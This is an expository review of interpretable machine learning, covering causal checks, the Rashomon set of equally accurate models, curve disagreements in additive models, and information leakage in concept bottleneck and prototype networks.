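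A jump can support a causal conclusion if doctors change the treatment at the threshold and patients on both sides are otherwise alike. The difference in deaths then measures the treatment's effect, much as an experiment would. But somebody has to know that both conditions hold. Caruana and colleagues found a jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 and another at 86. They suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, might explain the jump at 67. At 86, doctors may treat patients differently, or the jump may be an accident of the fit. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right, but it does show the jumps, which the smooth curves of a spline model can miss.

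### What a causal check requires

A causal check starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. The graph shows which confounders to measure. Drawing it requires knowledge of the subject, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. For example, study hours and grades would be correlated whichever way the arrow between them points.

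The data must also contain the relevant comparison. Recording who went to intensive care wouldn't help the invented hospital if every asthma patient went there, because there would be none in ordinary care to compare them with. If a few did receive ordinary care, doctors had probably judged them to be less ill, so their death rate might be well below 15 per cent. The hospital would then need a good measure of how ill each patient was on arrival.

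An experiment avoids the problem of unmeasured confounders by assigning treatments at random. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Few doctors would agree to withhold intensive care from asthma patients to improve a risk model. Murdoch and colleagues describe a more realistic approach, in which researchers use an interpretable model to identify a possible causal relationship, examine it with methods made for causal inference, and test it fully with an experiment. Zhao and Hastie likewise say that their plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

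Some developers build a causal graph into the model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model, such as the one Koh and colleagues built for knee X-rays, predicts all its concepts side by side. Causally reliable concept bottleneck models, a design from 2025, connect the concepts with causal arrows. If the graph for Koh and colleagues' imagined arthritis model has an arrow from arthritis to swelling and none in the other direction, overwriting the swelling value should leave the grade unchanged, just as changing the swelling in a real knee would not change the arthritis. Overwriting a cause of arthritis, such as an old injury, should change both the grade and the predicted swelling.

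A reader can then see the model's causal assumptions and dispute each one, which is an improvement on a list of weights. But a wrong graph is just as easy to read as a correct one. If the developers drew an arrow from swelling to arthritis, the model would treat swelling as a cause of arthritis. The graph also doesn't supply missing data, so even a correct graph of asthma, intensive care and death would not reveal the 15 per cent.

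A causal model may be less useful for prediction. Swelling helps a doctor recognise arthritis because arthritis causes it, but a model that used only the causes of arthritis would ignore swelling. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want a model for diagnosis or for choosing treatments.

### Short equations and mechanisms

Scientists face a similar problem when they use machine learning to look for laws of nature. A method called SINDy starts with a library of mathematical terms and builds an equation from the few it needs to describe the data. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that researchers treat such equations as interpretable merely because they are short. All 16 papers in their comparison link interpretability with short formulas, but only two also link it with physical meaning.

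One of their examples is a beam that is fixed at one end and bends by a distance $u$ when a force $F$ pushes on the other end. A program might find

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive numbers. An engineer recognises ordinary elastic bending in the $F$ term and stiffening in the $F^2$ term. She also sees that the equation must fail for large forces, because it predicts that pushing harder than $\lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$ would bend the beam less. But she can see this only because she already understands beams. If $F$ were the hours that a student spent revising and $u$ the test result, nobody could say what the two terms stood for, or whether the predicted decline was an error.

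In another example, the program finds an equation for how the concentration of a substance changes. Three of its terms stand for the known processes of flow, diffusion and chemical reaction. The equation also has a short term that matches no known process. Even if the equation predicts new data well, nobody can say what this term describes until someone derives it from physical principles.

Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a model in physics counts as interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic principles, or if it fills a known gap in a theory they have derived that way. Oddly, this means a large neural network can count as interpretable if it describes how a material stores energy, because the theory has a place for that quantity. It also means that Kepler's three laws of planetary motion were not interpretable when he published them between 1609 and 1619. It seems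 clearer to say that Kepler's laws were readable but that nobody yet knew the mechanism.

The difference matters when somebody asks what would happen under other conditions. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit the sun to the size of its orbit. It can't predict what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy, because the sun's mass doesn't appear in it. Newton's theory of gravity, which came about 70 years later, predicts that a planet in an orbit of the same size would then take about 71 per cent as long. Rowan and Doostan still think short equations are worth finding, because somebody may later derive them from known principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. They see little hope of that for the formula inside a neural network.

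## What does a check show when equally accurate models disagree?

Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing a feature can change the other curves of an additive model. The curves can also change when a developer fits the same features and data with a different program, and both models may predict equally well. One model's curves show how that model treats age or race, which may be all its auditor needs. But it is risky to treat a curve as a fact about the data, or to assume that the model will work as well in another hospital, if a model with a different curve passed the same test.

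### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four conflicting views of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that are nearly as good as the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it as

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) + \lambda\Omega(f) \le L(\hat f) + \lambda\Omega(\hat f) + \varepsilon\}$$

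Here $F$ is the kind of model, such as decision trees, and $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the data. $\Omega(f)$ measures the model's complexity, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest total of error and penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. Suppose each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and a 30 per cent error rate, for a total of 0.35. With a margin of 0.02, the set contains every tree with a total of at most 0.37, so a tree with four leaves can have an error rate of up to 33 per cent and a tree with eight leaves up to 29 per cent.

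Correlated features make the set large because one can stand in for another. Suppose a bank predicts its customers' spending, which equals their income $x_1$ plus random noise. Rent, $x_2$, has a correlation of $\rho$ with income. Both features have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. A model that moves a share $w$ of the weight from income to rent predicts $(1-w)x_1 + wx_2$, and its mean squared error is

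$$1 + 2w^2(1-\rho)$$

If rent and income have a correlation of 1, every value of $w$ gives the same error, so infinitely many models tie for best. If the correlation is 0.95, moving half the weight from income to rent raises the error only from 1 to 1.025. A test on a few hundred customers often couldn't detect that difference, although one model doesn't use rent and the other gives it the same weight as income.

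Noise has a similar effect. When chance plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in loan defaults, even the best model makes many mistakes and many others are nearly as accurate. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compare boosted trees, logistic regression and a two-layer additive model on 23 features of loan applicants. All three were between 72 and 74 per cent accurate. The researchers scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent, but the logistic regression's by only 2 per cent. Scrambling the share of available credit that applicants had used raised the logistic regression's loss by 23 per cent and made no difference to the additive model.

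Models in the same set can also make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. One measure of it is ambiguity, the share of cases on which the models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an ambiguity of about 52 per cent for a set of more than 2 million trees. This figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because a case counts even if only one tree differs from the rest, and adding trees can only raise the figure. A rejected applicant has a much stronger complaint if half the trees predict approval than if only one in 2 million does.

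### Different curves from the same records

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting additive models without pair terms. It used ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, ranging from 457 to 284,807 cases.

Two of the nine methods were versions of the explainable boosting machine. The standard version, which Chang and colleagues call dense, visits the features in turn and adds a small tree for each, so correlated features share the credit for a pattern. Their sparse version always adds the tree that reduces the error most, so a strong feature can account for a pattern before a weaker, correlated one gets any weight. The other methods included XGBoost limited to trees with one split, smooth splines, and FLAM, which penalises changes in a curve and so produces long flat stretches.

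| Method | Average AUC, ten datasets | Worst-case recovery of known curves (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense explainable boosting machine | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| Spline | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| Sparse explainable boosting machine | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

Being readable reduced the additive models' accuracy only slightly. For comparison, a random forest had an average AUC of 0.855, and boosted trees that could combine features had 0.866.

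The models' curves differed much more than their AUCs. One dataset records six features for each of 6,172 defendants from Broward County and whether they reoffended. On these data, the methods in the top five rows had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a smaller spread than the variation of about 0.015 between repeated runs of the same method. Yet the spline showed a strong effect of race, while the sparse boosting machine showed practically none. The risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in the spline model, but length of stay had no effect in FLAM.

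The sparse model's formula hardly uses race, but the data may still contain a racial pattern that the model captures through other features. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which curve is closer to the causal truth. They recommend dense models for finding possible bias, since these at least show a pattern that someone can investigate.

For the last column of the table, the researchers kept the real features from six of the datasets but replaced the outcomes with ones that a known additive model had generated, so they could measure how far each fitted curve was from the true one. On each dataset, the best method scored 100 and the worst 0, and the table gives the average of each method's lowest scores across five ways of generating the outcomes. Methods tended to do best on outcomes generated by a model of their own kind. Splines were the most misleading, in that they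 ranked much better on accuracy than on recovering the true curves.

In this experiment, the tree-based methods also learned abrupt changes in risk at blood pressures of 175 and 225 even when the true curve was smooth. The dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which researchers attribute to doctors starting stronger treatment, are therefore weaker evidence of a treatment effect than they seem. Researchers should at least check whether methods other than trees and splines also find them.

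### What sparse models cost small groups

Chang and colleagues then compared how well the dense and sparse boosting machines predicted outcomes for different groups. They used cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened. The second dataset, Adult, contains US census records from 1994, and the models predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset and group | People | Sparse model's loss compared with the dense model's |
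|---|---|---|
| Broward County, all | 6,172 | +0.49% |
| Broward County, white | 2,103 | −0.02% |
| Broward County, Black | 3,175 | +0.72% |
| Broward County, Asian | 31 | +6.48% |
| Broward County, Native American | 11 | −2.26% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | +5.27% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | +5.17% |
| Adult, "Other" | 271 | +19.05% |

Their explanation is that a sparse method can ignore a feature that matters only to a small group, because doing so barely affects the overall loss. The Broward County figures are weak evidence for this, because a few unusual cases among 31 people could produce a difference of 6 per cent, and the even smaller Native American group did better under the sparse model. The groups in Adult are larger, but the two models were not equally good on that dataset. The sparse model's overall loss was 5 per cent higher, even though the models' AUCs differed by only 0.002.

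A better test is to remove one feature from the dense model and fit it again. Removing sex raised the loss on Adult by 5.78 per cent for the 10,771 women and by 1.54 per cent for the 21,790 men. Removing race raised the overall loss by only 0.15 per cent, but raised it by 5.61 per cent for the 311 people in the category that covers Native Americans. An auditor who requires a flat curve for race or sex may therefore get a model that makes worse predictions for the people that requirement was meant to protect.

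### A sudden drop at 332

The study includes a model of deaths in intensive care, fitted to the records of 24,508 patients. One feature, PFratio, measures how well a patient's body moves oxygen from the air into the blood. In the boosting machine's curve for PFratio, the risk of death drops sharply at 332.

Doctors usually don't measure PFratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. So although nothing special happens in the body at 332, that value in these records often meant that a doctor had seen no need for the test.

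The model can fail if a hospital changes how it records PFratio. Suppose the hospital buys a monitor that measures everyone's PFratio. Healthy patients would then have values such as 410 or 450, so they would miss the drop in predicted risk at 332 and their predicted risk may be too high. A very sick patient whose test result went missing would be recorded as 332 and get a low predicted risk. If the hospital began filling in missing values with an average of 320, untested patients would also miss the drop. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal these problems, because those records contain the same filled-in values as the training records.

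A reader can spot the drop in the boosting machine's curve, but only someone who knows the average will understand it. The spline model had almost the same AUC on these data (0.828 against 0.834), but its smooth curve can't drop at a single value. The filled-in values instead distorted the curve between 300 and 600, and the model underestimated the risk of patients whose PFratio really was in that range. Hardly anyone would notice this by looking at the curve. The developers could add a separate yes-or-no feature for whether a doctor ordered the test. This would make the pattern obvious, but the model would still depend on doctors continuing to order the test for the same kinds of patient.

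### When the population changes

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) explains that many models fit held-out data equally well but process the information in substantially different ways, so the test cannot show which of them will keep working elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. According to Rudin and colleagues' summary, it studied large systems for tasks such as reading images of eyes and skin and predicting patients' risks from health records, and found that changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, could dramatically change the finished model's behavior.

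Readable models can have the same problem. If the bank uses its two models in a city where rent is unrelated to income, the correlation $\rho$ falls to zero. The model that uses only income still has an error of 1, but the error of the model that splits the weight rises from 1.025 to 1.5. The bank's original test couldn't have revealed this. But a reader can see the weight on rent and ask whether rents follow incomes in the new city. It is much harder to think of that question when inspecting a neural network.

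There is little direct evidence on whether interpretable models work better than black boxes when the population changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared a spline-based additive model with pair terms to LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. The study removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained both models on the rest, and tested them on the removed region. A search program had chosen regions that a simpler model predicted poorly. The relationship between features and outcome stayed the same, so the models only had to fill a gap.

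The researchers excluded datasets on which both models failed or both did very well, which left 22. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The additive model's $R^2$ fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of them. For the strength of concrete, for instance, it fell by 0.19, compared with 0.46 for LightGBM. On average the additive model's fall was smaller by 0.25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Two datasets account for much of this difference, and without them it is about 0.10.

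The advantage probably comes from smoothness rather than readability. A spline can continue a trend across a gap, while trees predict in flat steps. Explainable boosting machines also predict in steps, so they may not share the advantage. The model that did well is also hard to read because it has a term for every pair of features, so 23 features would give 253 heat maps. Above all, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only gaps, so their experiment doesn't cover the kind of broken correlation that made the rent model fail. They also used only numerical features and only one black box.

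Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes. To simulate a change in the data when predicting numbers, they removed one quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on it. Explainable boosting machines, short equations and neural additive models stayed at the top of the ranking, while decision trees and polynomial models ranked lower than before. For yes-or-no predictions, they changed the share of positive cases and found no clear ranking with or without the change. A ranking can't show whether the top method is still good enough to use, because all the methods may have become worse.

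Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee that has the same limitation. They assume that the mix of people changes but that people with the same features still have the same chance of each outcome. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, then any model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best before the change is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after it. For a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, that limit is 0.00005. If only the share of women changes, starting from 50 per cent, the guarantee holds only up to about 50.5 per cent. Models may well stay within the margin after larger changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't apply to the hospital's new monitor, because the monitor changes what a PFratio of 332 means.

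### Choosing from all the good trees

Rudin and colleagues regard the Rashomon effect mainly as an opportunity. If many models are equally accurate, some of them are probably simple, and an organisation can choose a simple one that is also fair or that fits what experts know. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that, for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes. In the loan data, a tree with seven leaves was about 72 per cent accurate, roughly the same as the boosted trees.

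To make such a choice, people need to see the alternatives, but an ordinary program returns only one tree. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) reports that running such a program repeatedly on random samples of the data produced many duplicates, and that most of the trees were too inaccurate or too large to belong to the set. The paper also presents TreeFARMS, a program guaranteed to find every tree in the set. TreeFARMS can search exhaustively because the penalty on leaves rules out large trees. In the earlier example, a tree with 38 leaves would exceed the limit of 0.37 even if it made no mistakes.

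Rudin and colleagues report that TreeFARMS takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size, and that similar programs exist for additive models and point scores. Newer work, such as *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), aims to make the search for trees more efficient. Once the trees are listed, a program can pick out those that satisfy a fairness limit, or those in which more prior offences never lower the predicted risk. The viewer TimberTrek displays the 1,365 best trees for the Broward County data, so a judge could also reject a tree for a reason that nobody had written down in advance.

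If a lender claims that no accurate tree can do without postcode, an auditor with a complete list of the accurate trees can search it for one that does. If there is none, the lender is right, at least for trees of that kind and within that margin. Nobody could establish this by inspecting a single model. The list can also show the smallest and largest part that race plays in any good tree, a range that one curve would not show. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that averaging many good models into one doesn't avoid the problem, since there may be many equally good averages too.

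*The Rashomon Set Has It All* provides some evidence that searching the set is enough to find trees that are fair, stable or robust. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary, the set contained individual trees that did as well as models trained specifically for each property. But the study evaluated the properties separately, so the fairest tree may not be the most robust one.

How much the choice improves fairness depends on how much the trees differ. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues examine how much unfairness developers can remove this way, and whether an arbitrary pick from the set would do just as well. A tree can also look fair by chance. If the data contain only 100 people from a group who should not be flagged, an estimated false positive rate of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Among a thousand trees, some will look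 fair on those 100 people by accident, and a search for the fairest tree will tend to find them. The developers therefore need to test the tree they pick on fresh data.

The same freedom helps an organisation that only wants to look fair. It could search the list for a tree that doesn't use race and publish it, even if it relies on proxies for race. An auditor who sees only the published tree can't tell how the organisation chose it.

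Publishing the whole list would help, but it could also reveal the data used to train the models. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave as many as 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the records. The program reconstructed them more accurately when given more trees, especially if the trees differed widely. A hospital might therefore prefer to show the list to an auditor in confidence.

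Differences between trees can also help with robustness. Hsu and colleagues altered cases so that the best tree got them wrong, then tested the other trees on the altered cases. Trees that often disagreed with the best one tended to do better, so an organisation could switch to one of those after an attack without training a new model. Switching helps only after somebody has noticed the failure and knows the right answers for some of the affected cases.

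Choosing a tree in advance is harder when nobody has sampled the new population. All the trees on the list did well on the old data, so those data can't show which will keep doing well. The fairest tree on old records also may not be the fairest in use. The results of Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, changed between the tests and the pilot. In the bank's case, income was the better choice, but seeing that required knowing how the new city sets its rents.

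## Do neural networks built to be interpretable show what they compute?

The bank's model was easy to question because the input labeled "rent" was the customer's actual rent. Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks also end in a short formula, but a neural network calculates its inputs from pixels. If the input labeled "bone spurs" also depends on something else in the X-ray, a reader can follow the formula exactly and still misunderstand the prediction.

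### From pixels to a label

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe both designs as a chain of three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a deep neural network, turns the image into long lists of numbers.
2. A middle layer turns those lists into values with a meaning. In a concept bottleneck model, each value is a score for a named concept. In a prototype network, each value measures how similar part of the image is to a stored patch.
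3. A final layer, usually a weighted sum, turns these values into a label.

Suppose an arthritis model gives an X-ray a score of 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for joint narrowing. The final layer multiplies the scores by 2 and 3, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives 1.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.4. The total is above zero, so the model predicts arthritis. A reader can see that bone spurs contributed three times as much as narrowing, but not why the spurs scored 0.9, because that calculation may involve millions of weights.

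ProtoViT, a recent prototype network, stores each prototype as up to four lists of numbers, one for each small piece of a patch. It compares them with the best-matching pieces of a new image by calculating

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p_k \cdot z_k}{\lVert p_k\rVert\,\lVert z_k\rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the number of pieces, $p_k$ is the stored list for piece $k$, and $z_k$ is the encoder's list for the matching piece of the new image. Each term is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a perfect match of four pieces scores 4. The stored lists come from real training photographs, so the network can display a picture next to each score. But the score is calculated only from the lists, so two patches count as similar if the encoder gives them similar lists, whether or not they look alike to a person.

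A model with a correct final layer can also give wrong answers because its encoder makes mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model checks pictures of completed Sudoku puzzles. The model has a concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, recording whether it contains every digit exactly once, and a puzzle is valid only if all 27 concepts hold. Anyone can confirm that this rule is right, but if the encoder gets each concept wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24 per cent of valid puzzles. The named concepts do make such mistakes easier to correct, since a person can check one doubtful row and one doubtful block instead of the whole puzzle.

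### How a score can mean more than its name

Tests of concept accuracy reveal mistakes about concepts. A subtler fault is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not contain. In an invented example, a model has a single concept, bone spurs, and must predict which patients will need a new knee, which depends only on whether the joint has narrowed.

| Bone spurs? | Joint narrowed? | Score for "bone spurs" | Needs a new knee? |
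|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.75 | no |
| no | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| no | no | 0.05 | no |

Rounding the scores at 0.5 gives the right answer about bone spurs every time, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. But the scores also encode whether the joint has narrowed, and a flexible final layer can use them to predict every operation correctly. A reader would conclude that the model bases its predictions on bone spurs, and would probably interpret the difference between 0.95 and 0.75 as a difference in confidence.

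Correcting one of this model's concept scores can make its prediction worse. Suppose the model gives an X-ray a spur score of 0.95, and a radiologist sees that the spur is an artefact and changes the score to 0. The final layer then treats the patient like those in the bottom row and predicts no operation, although the joint is as narrow as before. The correct replacement was 0.25, but nobody could have known that from the concept's name.

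*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how concept scores in a medical model could carry hidden information. The model recommends cancer treatments using concepts that pathologists read from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts records. If the model also encodes signs of spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor can't properly supervise its recommendations or safely correct the score.

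### The first demonstrations

Leakage depends partly on how developers train the model, and Koh and colleagues had tried three ways. In independent training, the final part learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, developers train the concept network first and then fit the final part to its scores. In joint training, they adjust both parts at once to minimise

$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{label}}$$

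where the two $L$ terms measure the errors on the concepts and on the label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ is small, the model can lower the total by making a concept score a slightly worse measure of its concept and a better clue to the label.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays to test whether a concept's score carries other information. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's typical error in grading arthritis ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had to work out the concept from the X-ray, which should have put them at a disadvantage, but their errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, so they must have passed other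 information about the knee through the score.

Margeloiu and colleagues considered the separately trained models much closer to the true concepts, and suggested that independent training might be the only way to make the design work as intended. In their own results, however, the sequential models also had lower errors than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, though by much less, which was already a hint of a wider problem.

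Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a concept's score. The map for a bird's leg colour did not highlight the leg, and the map for its wing pattern covered the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, since saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit concept models. But the result has a plausible explanation. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in that dataset, so a network can give the right leg colour by recognising the species from its head. The score would then be wrong for a bird with unusual legs.

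Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so the answers couldn't distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on only the two scores, told odd from even with 69 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A 9 may resemble a 4 more than a 0 does, and the second network can use such differences.

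In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model received only two of the concepts. When one of those is true and the other false, the label depends entirely on the missing third. The best possible AUC from the true values of those two concepts is therefore 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Mahinpei and colleagues gave another model an extra, unnamed value, hoping it would represent the missing concept and keep that information out of the two named scores. It didn't do so reliably, and the named scores still mixed several concepts. Training the scores to be uncorrelated didn't fix this either, because two uncorrelated values can still contain a lot of information about each other.

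### Measuring leakage

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models, differing only in $\lambda$, on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both models scored 100 per cent on the concepts and on the labels. They then replaced all the concept scores with the true values, which should not have reduced accuracy. One model's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

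To measure the problem directly, they compare how much a score reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, $\hat c_i$ is the score for concept $i$, $c_i$ is its true value and $y$ is the label. $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the invented knee example, with all four rows equally common, the presence or absence of bone spurs gives no information about the operation, but the score determines it completely. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A similar measure covers leaked information about other concepts.

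Across eight test settings, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost when the concepts were corrected ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, one of the two sets of real images, so a developer shouldn't rely on the measure alone. Calculating the measure also requires the true concept values, which many organisations don't have.

Other groups published measures of leakage at about the same time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well a simple classifier predicts the label from the model's concept scores and from the true concepts. It illustrates leakage with a model whose score for the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model partly relies on to recognise men. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also use information theory in *Measuring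 Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to find out what causes leakage. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts that a task needs. It also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when they used a weighted sum as the final layer but the label depended on the concepts in a more complicated way. A weighted sum is the easiest final layer to read, but using one for a complicated task can make the concept scores less trustworthy. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage without removing it.

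A more drastic remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the two parts independently. The final layer of the invented knee model would then receive a 1 whether the original score was 0.95 or 0.75. Parisini and colleagues regard such "hard" models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident because they had found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no values could together reveal more about handwritten digits than expected.

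*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a score for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. The paper proposes also penalising the extra information.

### Whether to remove it

All these remedies can worsen predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is for real tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore argues that some leakage is benign, provided the extra information fills the gap left by the missing concepts and sits in a part of the model that corrections don't change. In the knee example, the model would keep a score that reflects only bone spurs and store information about the narrowing elsewhere, so that overwriting the score wouldn't delete it.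 To encourage this, training also penalises wrong labels that the model gives after receiving all the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent, recognised the named concepts about equally well, and improved when people corrected those concepts. For the average species, 4.3 of its five largest weights were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the model without leakage trained from different random starting points.

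This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that a reader can see how the model works. The improvement of 26 percentage points must come from information not covered by any named concept, and a list of the five largest weights can't show what 500 unnamed values contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also gives only a partial explanation when concepts are missing. That seems wrong for the final step, because if a hard model uses 22 yes-or-no values, those values fully determine its answer, even if the answer is often mistaken.

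The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A birdwatcher would reasonably prefer the more accurate model. But an auditor checking whether a skin cancer model relies on rulers or pen marks in the photographs can't rule that out while hundreds of unnamed values feed into the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if a concept list is incomplete and nobody can extend it, the task isn't suitable for a concept model with the available data.

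Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the same few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and found that 72 used one collection of bird photographs, some of whose concept labels are noisy, missing or subjective. Few people need to correct a model's labels for a bird's features. Results may differ in medicine, because experts supply the concepts and a correction can change a patient's treatment.

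### Prototypes taken from cars

Prototype networks don't need concept labels, but without them a reader has to guess from a picture what each prototype stands for. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Hoffmann and colleagues were the first to question this approach, in 2021. They objected that the similarity scores compare the outputs of an uninterpretable encoder, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two patches share anything a person would recognise.

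Baniecki and Biecek tested how much the prototype pictures matter. They trained ProtoViT to recognise 200 species of bird, replaced its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and readjusted the network. They chose the car patch with the most similar encoding for each prototype. They repeated this with three encoders.

| Encoder | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
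|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The best version still identified almost 86 per cent of the birds by comparing them with cars. One version recognised a small seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to be based on colour, such as blue feathers with blue paint.

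The network does nearly as well with plainly absurd explanations because its final layer can identify a species from distances to almost any sufficiently varied set of reference points. Similarly, a navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to several rocks instead of several lighthouses. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network's explanations are true, though the experiment doesn't prove that a network with bird prototypes gives false ones.

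When a prototype network matches one woodpecker's head to another, a reader will naturally assume that it has recognised the shape of the head, but it may have responded only to a patch of red. Baniecki and Biecek call this tendency visual confirmation bias, and user studies of prototype explanations have also examined it. A reader could test the assumption by changing the colour in the photograph and running the network again, but the same test would work on a black-box model.

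PIP-Net is a prototype network designed to abstain when an image resembles nothing it was trained on. Researchers tested versions trained on skin lesions and on bone X-rays by giving them photographs of birds. These versions treated about 65 per cent of the birds as similar to their training images and never abstained as intended. A hospital that relied on this safeguard could get a confident diagnosis for an image that isn't of a patient.

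Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who tampers with a prototype network can make it give wrong answers while its explanations look normal. They think concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate in these ways, because people can check a named concept against the image.

### Does a concept layer make a network more robust?

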